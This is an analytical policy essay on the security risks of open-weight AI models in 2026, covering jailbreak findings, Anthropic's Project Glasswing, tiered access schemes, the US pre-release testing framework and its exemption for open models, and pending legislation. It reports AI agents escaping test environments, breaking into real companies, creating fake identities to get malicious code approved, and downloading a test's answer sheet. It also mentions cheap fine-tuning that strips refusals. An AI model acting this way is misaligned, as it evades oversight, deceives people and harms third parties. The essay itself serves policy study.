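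UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) in November 2026. Lopez Conte describes growing risks from the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and says that policy has not kept pace. This is an international body's judgement that the risk is rising, not a count of attacks. UNIDIR had started a project on the problem in August 2025, asking how such groups could get AI capabilities and which policies might prevent it.

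There is fairly good evidence that attackers are interested in open models, but much less about how many attacks succeeded because of them. To attribute a successful attack to an open model, an investigator would have to establish that the attacker used that model and could not have done as well with another tool. Even the first is difficult when people run models privately. A closed provider can publish the misuse it finds in its own records, but Z.ai has no records of what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. A count of reported cases would therefore tend to make closed models look worse than they are and open models look better.

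Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are plausible, and we can't tell from one successful defence which effect is larger.

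### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models have many of the same problems, and the evidence supports much of this claim. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Paris Peace Forum describes attackers trying both kinds of model. The strength of safeguards also depends partly on the developer's effort. DeepSeek's hosted service failed FAR.AI's tests almost completely, while GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests even when downloaded.

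The worst containment incidents of 2026 also involved closed models, and were far more serious than Kimi K3's download of an answer sheet. The Next Web reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments that summer and broke into real companies' systems. In a separate case, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Callahan writes that the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, created fake online identities and tried to persuade software developers to approve malicious code, but that no real-world harm followed.

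But these incidents are weak evidence of how closed models behave with their protections in place. AISI had turned the safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Frontier Security pointed out that the other American models were either unreleased or running with deliberately lowered safeguards. With Kimi K3, anyone can turn off or lower the safeguards, not just testers.

Open and closed models therefore both face jailbreaks and attempted misuse, and both tend to exploit gaps in tests. Open weights also let users train refusals away, make unlimited attempts unmonitored, and keep a faulty version forever. Closed providers can fail to act on a problem, as DeepSeek did with the old jailbreak, but they can correct that later.

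Closed models are more capable, so a jailbreak of one can be more dangerous while it lasts. This matters most in the months before open models catch up, but a closed provider can use that time to repair its safeguards and give defenders a head start. When a developer publishes a frontier model's weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day.

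## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for defenders, and other forms of limited access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped these organisations could fix their products before attackers had a comparable model. Glasswing is a form of closed access because Anthropic has not shared the weights. It is relevant to open-weight release because Thinking Machines proposes to start the same way and publish weights at the end, if the evidence allows.

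### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of what the model could do. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

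Outside testers agreed that this was a large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that rate.

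The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model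 had estimated or close to it.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that "almost none of them has been patched" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details, since they would help attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm the company had it at the time, but they can't use the hashes to check the totals now.

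The backlog remained in autumn. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. These figures cover all Claude models and probably make the response look worse than it was. Some reports were recent, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. The count also excludes fixes companies made to their own code, which don't depend on volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

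Anthropic widened access several times over the year. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class that blocked cyber work useful for both attack and defence. In August business customers could use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their code, and in October Anthropic introduced three levels of vetted access.

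### A head start, as with a newly found flaw

Glasswing extends the custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Researchers usually wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users also have time to install the fix. Thinking Machines makes the same comparison, saying that early access gives defenders time with a model before everyone else can use it.

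The comparison is helpful but has limits. A researcher who reports one flaw usually waits for one maker to fix it, and can wait longer if the fix proves difficult. Mythos Preview found flaws in thousands of products at once, and Anthropic couldn't extend the deadline because it depended on when someone else would release a comparable model. Publishing fixes is also risky. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's public fixes into working attacks before users had the update, so a programme that produces many more fixes also gives attackers many more clues.

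Developers had tried staged and restricted releases before. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of its language model GPT-2, because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two outside researchers had already trained and published a similar model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first in its series of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. OpenAI could have withheld the remaining versions at any stage, but Meta could not recover the weights once a recipient had shared them.

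### From hosted use to full download

Many arrangements fall between a private model and a public download, and they differ in what the user can do and how much control the provider keeps.

| Form of access | What the user gains | What the provider can monitor or revoke | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results only | Patches or alerts, with no direct use of the model | All use | Doesn't cover work that the product's designers did not plan for |
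| Vetted users on a hosted service | Powerful abilities with fewer blocks | Requests and accounts | An approved user misuses the model or loses a password |
| Monitored public access | Ordinary use without special approval | Requests, accounts and the model itself | Jailbreaks get through, and filters block honest work |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A model adapted to the user's own data | Training data, requests and the adapted model | Fine-tuning removes refusals |
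| Inspection by approved researchers | A view of the model's internal workings | Who has access, and what they run if they work on the provider's servers | The provider can turn away its critics |
| Gated download | Private use and freedom to alter the model | Who received a copy, but not what they do with it | One recipient leaks the weights |
| Weights inside protected hardware | Local use without sending data to the provider | Whether the device has permission to run the model | Someone extracts the weights from one device |
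| Full download | Private use, inspection and alteration without permission | Nothing | The developer can't correct a mistake in existing copies |

In August, Anthropic began offering customers finished results from Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. In its scanning product, Mythos 5 examines the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack, but a customer such as a hospital mostly wants the fixes. Because the list of flaws would still help an attacker, Anthropic limits scans to code that the customer owns.

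**Vetted access** is for people who need to direct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to attacks and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users.
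- **Specialized Access** is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and normally must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations seeking either of the higher access levels must also attest that they carry out background checks. Much of this relies on the applicant's word, so monitoring still matters after approval. If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access.

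**Monitored public access** gives up most of the vetting and relies on filters, which can be too strict. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's head of product for research said the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that the model might turn away some legitimate security work.

**Hosted fine-tuning** comes closer to what people like about open weights. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets customers train a model with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. A customer could use this to remove refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples, for less than $0.20. But the provider still hosts the altered model, so it can test the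 model, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it down.

**Inspection** would let approved researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Thinking Machines says such work on open weights revealed that refusals are shallow, because they depend heavily on a single pattern of internal activity and on the first few words of an answer. Those researchers didn't need a developer's permission. A company that approves each project might reject the ones most likely to embarrass it, so an outside body would judge applications better.

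Meta tried **gated downloads** with LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues suggest following the approach of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data to approved researchers who meet security standards. Better checks would reduce the chance of a leak but not its consequences. They also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving the weights. This seems much safer for dangerous models, though researchers give up privacy and some freedom.

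**Protected hardware** could in principle let people run a model locally while the provider keeps control of it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner. The provider sends encrypted weights, and the device decrypts them only after proving that it is running approved software. The provider can also revoke access if the device has to renew its permission periodically. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes more permanent ways of tying a model to a device, including weights that run correctly only on one particular chip and chips from the company Taalas that have the weights built in.

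Today's hardware is not ready to protect the most dangerous models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), existing protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by states and other highly capable groups. It proposes a dedicated device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant shell. Gomes adds that most current systems protect ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models, though Nvidia has started to extend the protection to its AI chips. Providers would also be giving the protected hardware to the people it is supposed to keep out. An attacker could work on it for months and would need to succeed only once to release the weights to everyone.

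### Three proposals for widening access

Thinking Machines proposes releasing each model in stages. A release could start with a small group of defenders, widen to monitored public access and eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning in between. At each stage the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and could stop at any of them. A model that is too dangerous to publish now might become safe to publish once defences improve.

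The weakness of this staged approach is that the developer judges its own evidence while competitors are publishing. Thinking Machines acknowledges it hasn't yet settled what evidence justifies the next step, what should trigger a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without answers, a company could move through the stages on a commercial timetable and still claim to be cautious.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would set tiers by assessed risk. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would develop the tests and thresholds. Most models could still be open. A model above the threshold that offered clear scientific benefits might go only to verified researchers, and some future models might never be safe to open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is stricter and would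 rule out open weights for its highest tier.

Thresholds set outside the company would fix a problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss decision. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for measuring its model against a "moving target" without external oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. A shared standard would treat all three companies alike only if their governments agreed on it. The institutes that would have to write it have different mandates, and the tier between open and closed release depends partly on gated downloads, which are easy to leak.

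Gomes would put the controls in the chips that run the models. The main example is FlexHEG, a proposed design that adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to check that the chip follows agreed rules. The proposal starts with three:

1. Chips keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved instances that nobody can copy without authorisation.
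3. Chips report regularly that they are complying, and lose some abilities if they don't.

The first rule would miss the most important problem here, the removal of a model's safeguards. Gomes points out that this takes very little computing power, so it would fall far below any threshold for recording large training runs. The second rule would do more, but it would also end open weights in the ordinary sense for the most capable models, because people could download the file but couldn't run it without permission. Gomes presents this as a way to keep models open under supervision, but for frontier models it looks more like closed access with the model installed locally.

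The rules would also take years to have much effect, because existing chips would keep working without the controls and smaller models already run on ordinary computers. Gomes also recognises that a government able to switch off AI chips could use that power against critics or competitors. The suggested protection is to require several parties to approve any shutdown, as with nuclear weapons codes. This is sensible, but it makes the system harder to negotiate.

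Of the three approaches, the first two combined are the most practical in the near term. A developer can start staging its releases now, and an outside institute could decide when the developer may move to the next stage. Hardware controls may eventually help with models that should not be fully released but that hospitals or governments want to run themselves.

### Does staging only postpone the conflict?

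In a staged release that ends with publishing the weights, every earlier stage is a form of closed access. Once the public has the weights, the developer no longer has the control it needs to meet secure-by-design requirements for looking after the model. A developer that never reaches the last stage avoids this problem by not publishing the weights.

Delaying a release can still make it less dangerous. This is especially true of software, because a repaired flaw stays repaired in every updated copy. Someone who downloads a powerful model next year can't use it to exploit the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed if the target has updated Firefox. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that many partners now use the model to check code before they ship it, which prevents flaws from reaching customers. Delay therefore makes potential targets more secure by design, even though the model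 itself remains as dangerous as before.

How much defenders can do depends on how long open models take to catch up, which in this case was about seven months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and AISI found that it performed comparably to Mythos 5. The delay was at the upper end of the range AISI had estimated in July, although AISI had warned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would match April's sudden advances. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, so the first open one arrived slightly early.

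Seven months was enough for large companies with security teams to fix many flaws, but some defenders needed longer. Two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Patches also protect only those who install them. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers can use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders patch them.

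This suggests that developers could make a delay more valuable without making it longer. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could check and repair them, so more scanning adds little until checking and repair speed up. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, including by automating some of the repair work. Paying maintainers would also help, since credits for an AI service don't give volunteers more time to work.

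The delay can protect people even when the developer of an open model doesn't stage its release. Moonshot didn't run Glasswing, but the software that Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack was safer because of it. As long as closed models stay ahead and their makers share them with defenders early, defenders will have done some preparation before each open model arrives. Defenders also keep access to a better model. At AISI's earlier rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead lets the best closed model handle tasks nearly three times as long as the best open one can. A developer that immediately released the weights of the world's most capable model would remove both advantages, so it would have the strongest reason to stage its release.

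A similar delay would probably achieve less against biological weapons, because better screening of DNA orders, new vaccines and disease monitoring take years to put in place. If a model crossed a serious threshold in biology, seven months of early access would help researchers but would be a weak reason to publish the weights in the eighth month.

### Whom vetting leaves out

Vetting also excludes honest people. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is reasonable when places are scarce, but a regional hospital or a small country's tax office would never qualify. They benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, but this doesn't help with flaws in software that only they use. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers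 will probably need the most advanced tools.

Choosing participants also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI runs a similar vetting system. A security firm with access can offer its clients something a rival without it can't. The US government also has a say at Anthropic's highest level, which may deter foreign operators of power grids or banks. It has its own plans for trusted partners, which the next section covers.

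The October rules opened the programme to many more people but still favour established organisations. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get help confirming a flaw but can't apply for the level that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Many skilled hackers are self-taught and work alone, so some of the people best able to find flaws will fail these checks. Criminals with a registered company and clean records might pass them.

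The exclusion is greater between countries. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which big providers rent out computing, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, using a hosted model usually means sending data abroad to a company that can change its terms or withdraw the service. Running a smaller open-weight model on a local server avoids this, so Gomes argues that restricting open weights would increase poorer countries' dependence on foreign companies.

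Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, and includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions increased the overall risk. Defenders who fail Anthropic's checks also have an alternative to evading them. Since November, they and attackers alike have been able to download a model comparable to Mythos 5 without applying to anyone.

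## The 2026 US testing framework and its exemption for open models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a process for examining the most capable AI models before release. By August his administration had reportedly decided to exempt open-weight models. Officials would therefore review models that developers can correct or withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Most of the reasonable arguments for the exemption are objections to banning open models or testing their refusals, not to measuring a model's capabilities before release.

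### The June order

The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks before he signed this one on June 2, because he was worried about stifling innovation. The earlier version would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the signed order gives it up to 30.

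The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are above it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
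4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Taking part in the testing framework is voluntary, and the White House says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The order does not mention open weights, but a bar on licensing publication would protect them too.

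The order also aims to make targets harder to attack. It says CISA should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and the Treasury should form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Both measures address gaps in Project Glasswing, which mostly missed small organisations and found flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. They would also help against attackers who use open models, because a patch works no matter which model found the flaw.

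The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, checks some models for chemical and biological risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers. But the order sets no threshold for biology, where a few months' warning helps defenders least.

### The export-control directive

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a licensing scheme when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually.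 The restrictions on Anthropic were temporary, and by August business customers could use Mythos 5 through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

The directive didn't contradict the order, because the order's bar on licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and Commerce gets its export powers from other laws. But the directive made the framework less voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by Yicai, described the result as a soft compliance system in which a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain the basis for the restrictions.

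Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 13, just after the US government had cut off users' access to two Anthropic models by writing to the company. The government had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than even Mythos Preview in CAISI's later tests, so an attacker who lost access to Anthropic's models couldn't have replaced them with it. But if a model as strong as Mythos 5 had been released for download that week, Commerce couldn't have cut off access by writing to its developer.

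### What is known about the exemption

The administration finished its framework by the order's August 1 deadline and showed it to selected companies on August 4. It did not publish the text, so outsiders know about it only through people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after their release. While a covered model is under review, the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, log its users and limit its own employees' access.

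Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that companies that previewed the framework could not scan or photograph the document, and that the meaning of "covered frontier model" was still unclear. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. On September 10, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

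Sources describe the exemption differently. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, Wall Street Journal) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes one for open models in general.

This makes little difference in practice, because Ramkumar also reports that only the makers of closed American models are asked to submit them under the framework. A Chinese open model is outside the review whichever account is right. The wording could matter if the government later restricted Chinese open models and someone cited the framework in their defence. But a clause on interpreting a voluntary framework would be a weak defence against powers that come from other laws. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*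 (2026) reports that the question of Chinese models was still undecided and that officials had other tools for dealing with it.

Officials told companies that they might add open models to the framework later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says this could happen after a breakthrough in capabilities. No such change had become public by early December. If officials waited for a breakthrough and it came in an open model, people would already have the weights by the time officials decided to review models like it.

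Exempting "open" models from a pre-release review raises another difficulty, because every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights. A company might offer a model as a service in March and publish the weights in June, much as Thinking Machines proposes. Officials can review the model in March if they treat it as closed at that point. But if a plan to publish the weights is enough to make the model open, the company can avoid the review by announcing such a plan.

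### Muse Spark and Ergo

Meta's Muse Spark models show how odd the distinction can be. Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1 through an API on July 9, keeping the weights private. In August it disclosed that the model had broken into another company during a security test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Irregular, the firm running the test, said it had left an internet connection open by mistake. The model found a vulnerability in the company's service and used it to make unauthorised changes.

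Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, thinks it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 would need just because Meta intends to give it away (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The example is good but not clear-cut, because Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, which might not count as state of the art.

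Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Those figures don't show what an attacker could do with Ergo after removing its safeguards. Because Ergo is an open model, Amazon did not need to offer it for federal review and could decide how much to test it, apart from what state law requires. California's 2025 law on frontier models makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The law covers open-weight models too, but it doesn't let the state stop a release.

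Ergo probably added little risk, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost a month. The exemption would be much harder to defend if an American developer published a model at the frontier.

### Is there any point in reviewing an open model?

One argument for the exemption is that a review would achieve nothing, because people can strip out an open model's safeguards once they have it. Tech Brew gives this as one probable reason for the White House's decision. The argument works against a review that only counts refusals, but the government could run a worst-case test like those OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran, using classified tasks that no company has. A bad result would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the time before release is the last chance for anyone to act on it.

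MacCarthy answers the argument differently, pointing out that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models or bypass them by distillation, which means training another model on a closed model's answers. This is true but doesn't show that the two cases are alike. A company that hosts fine-tuning keeps control of the altered model. Distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place and passes some of that model's abilities to a second model, usually imperfectly.

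He mainly argues that the same capability carries the same risk, however people get the model. This is roughly right for the model's own misbehaviour. Kimi K3, an open model, found an internet connection that its testers had left open, as Muse Spark 1.1 did, though it didn't break into anything. The risk of deliberate misuse is, if anything, higher for an open model, because it has no service-side safeguards. An open model adds less risk when people can already download something comparable, but officials could allow for that when they set the threshold, without exempting open models as a class.

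### Who would bear the burden

A voluntary American scheme can do little about the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If the review covered open models, only American developers would have to wait for it. Supporters of the exemption expect users to switch to Chinese models if American ones are released later or are harder to get.

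Users already have reason to switch to Chinese open models, because the best of them is well ahead of the best American one. The administration wants to reverse this. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told an interviewer that it was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the whole world to prefer it. A ban on American open models would work against that aim. A review is a much smaller burden, since its maximum of 30 days is about a sixth of the roughly six months by which Ergo already trails the frontier. The security requirements might be a greater burden than the delay. A large company can restrict access to a model and log everyone who uses it, but a start-up may have to build that system from scratch and go without its own best model in the meantime.

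The exemption may favour American open developers less than it seems to. Nolan reports that some were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that the government had apparently approved. A bank, for example, might well choose a model that officials had examined. Letting open developers volunteer for the same review would address this with little added burden.

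Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could also give Chinese laboratories a "boost", which the administration probably doesn't want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

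Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. According to Yicai, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block risky models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to an alliance that opposes early restrictions on open models. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that people run them on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump the week before officials presented the framework. None of this settles who is right. The developers who could best explain what review would cost small companies were mostly absent from the discussions.

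### What controls can reach after publication

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, since weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. MacCarthy replies that most people still get dangerous models through a few companies subject to American law. They download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. MacCarthy adds that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people still get them.

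A rule for cloud providers would matter a great deal for a very large model like Inkling, but much less for gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one data-centre chip. Enforcement would be hard even in the cloud, because providers don't routinely inspect what customers run on rented machines and an altered model under a new name is difficult to recognise. Alibaba runs its own large hosting site in China, and file-sharing networks have no owner to regulate.

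The value of a ban also depends on the kind of harm. If a ban made powerful hacking models inconvenient to get, some petty criminals would give up and there would be fewer attacks, but a capable state would still have the model. With biological weapons, the worst outcome might take only one determined group, so a control that stops nine groups in ten is much less reassuring. The comparison with guns therefore fits ordinary cybercrime better than the rarest and most serious harms.

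Export controls are even weaker against published weights. They worked against Anthropic because it kept its models on its own servers. US export rules generally don't apply to published software. The Biden administration followed the same principle in a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department could try to stop an American developer before it uploaded a model, but this would closely resemble the licensing that the June order disclaims, and the developer might challenge it in court as a restriction on speech.

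The long dispute over encryption offers a precedent. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Supporters later exported the code legally by printing it as a book, which people overseas scanned into computers. In 2000, the government largely stopped controlling public encryption code. A large model would be far harder to print than PGP, but its file spreads just as easily over the internet.

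For Chinese models there is the further problem that export controls apply to what leaves the country, and the weights are coming in. Axios lists other tools that the administration has considered, including the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign companies, and rules on technology supply chains. Each would reach something different:

| Tool | What it could reach | What it would miss |
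|---|---|---|
| Export controls on a model | American hosted services and unpublished weights | Published weights and models from abroad |
| Entity List | A Chinese laboratory's supply of American chips and services | Models it has already published |
| Supply-chain rules | American businesses that use a named foreign model | Private use and renamed copies |
| Rules for hosting sites and clouds | Easy downloads and rented computing | Foreign sites, file sharing and private machines |
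| An official advisory | Cautious companies and agencies | Anyone who ignores it |

The supply-chain rules have worked for ordinary software. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The ban also stopped updates to existing customers, who had to replace the software because it soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded model would keep working after a similar ban because it needs nothing further from its maker.

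In 2025 the administration also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches the models caused. Of these ideas, this is the closest to secure by design, because it makes the hosting company responsible, and that company can add filters and watch for abuse. A clinic that rented a model on these terms would be better protected. But the guarantee would be hard to give honestly, and a customer who didn't want to be monitored could still download the weights.

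MacCarthy concludes that the United States needs China's cooperation and would have more leverage if every model, open or closed, had to pass American safety checks to enter the American market. The threat of exclusion might work on a laboratory that earns money from American customers of its hosted service. It would have less effect on one that gives weights away to gain influence, since Americans could keep using the weights without paying the laboratory.

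### The proposals in Congress

In August, Representative Ted Lieu was promoting an AI Kill Switch Act that, as written, would exclude open-weight models. Lieu's explanation, which his office posted online, is that "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models" after they have put them on the internet. That is a sensible reason to exclude these models from a kill switch, which is a remedy for use after release, but it also makes testing them before release more important.

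The FRONTIER Act is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after the draft it was based on, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's work on a model, or its deployment, would "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. As written, this could cover a developer that publishes weights as well as one that sells access. But the developer of an open model could argue in its defence that its release added too little risk to be a material contribution if the attacker could have downloaded a similar model from someone else.

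By December there were three main proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The most important question for open weights is whether the regulator has to act before publication.

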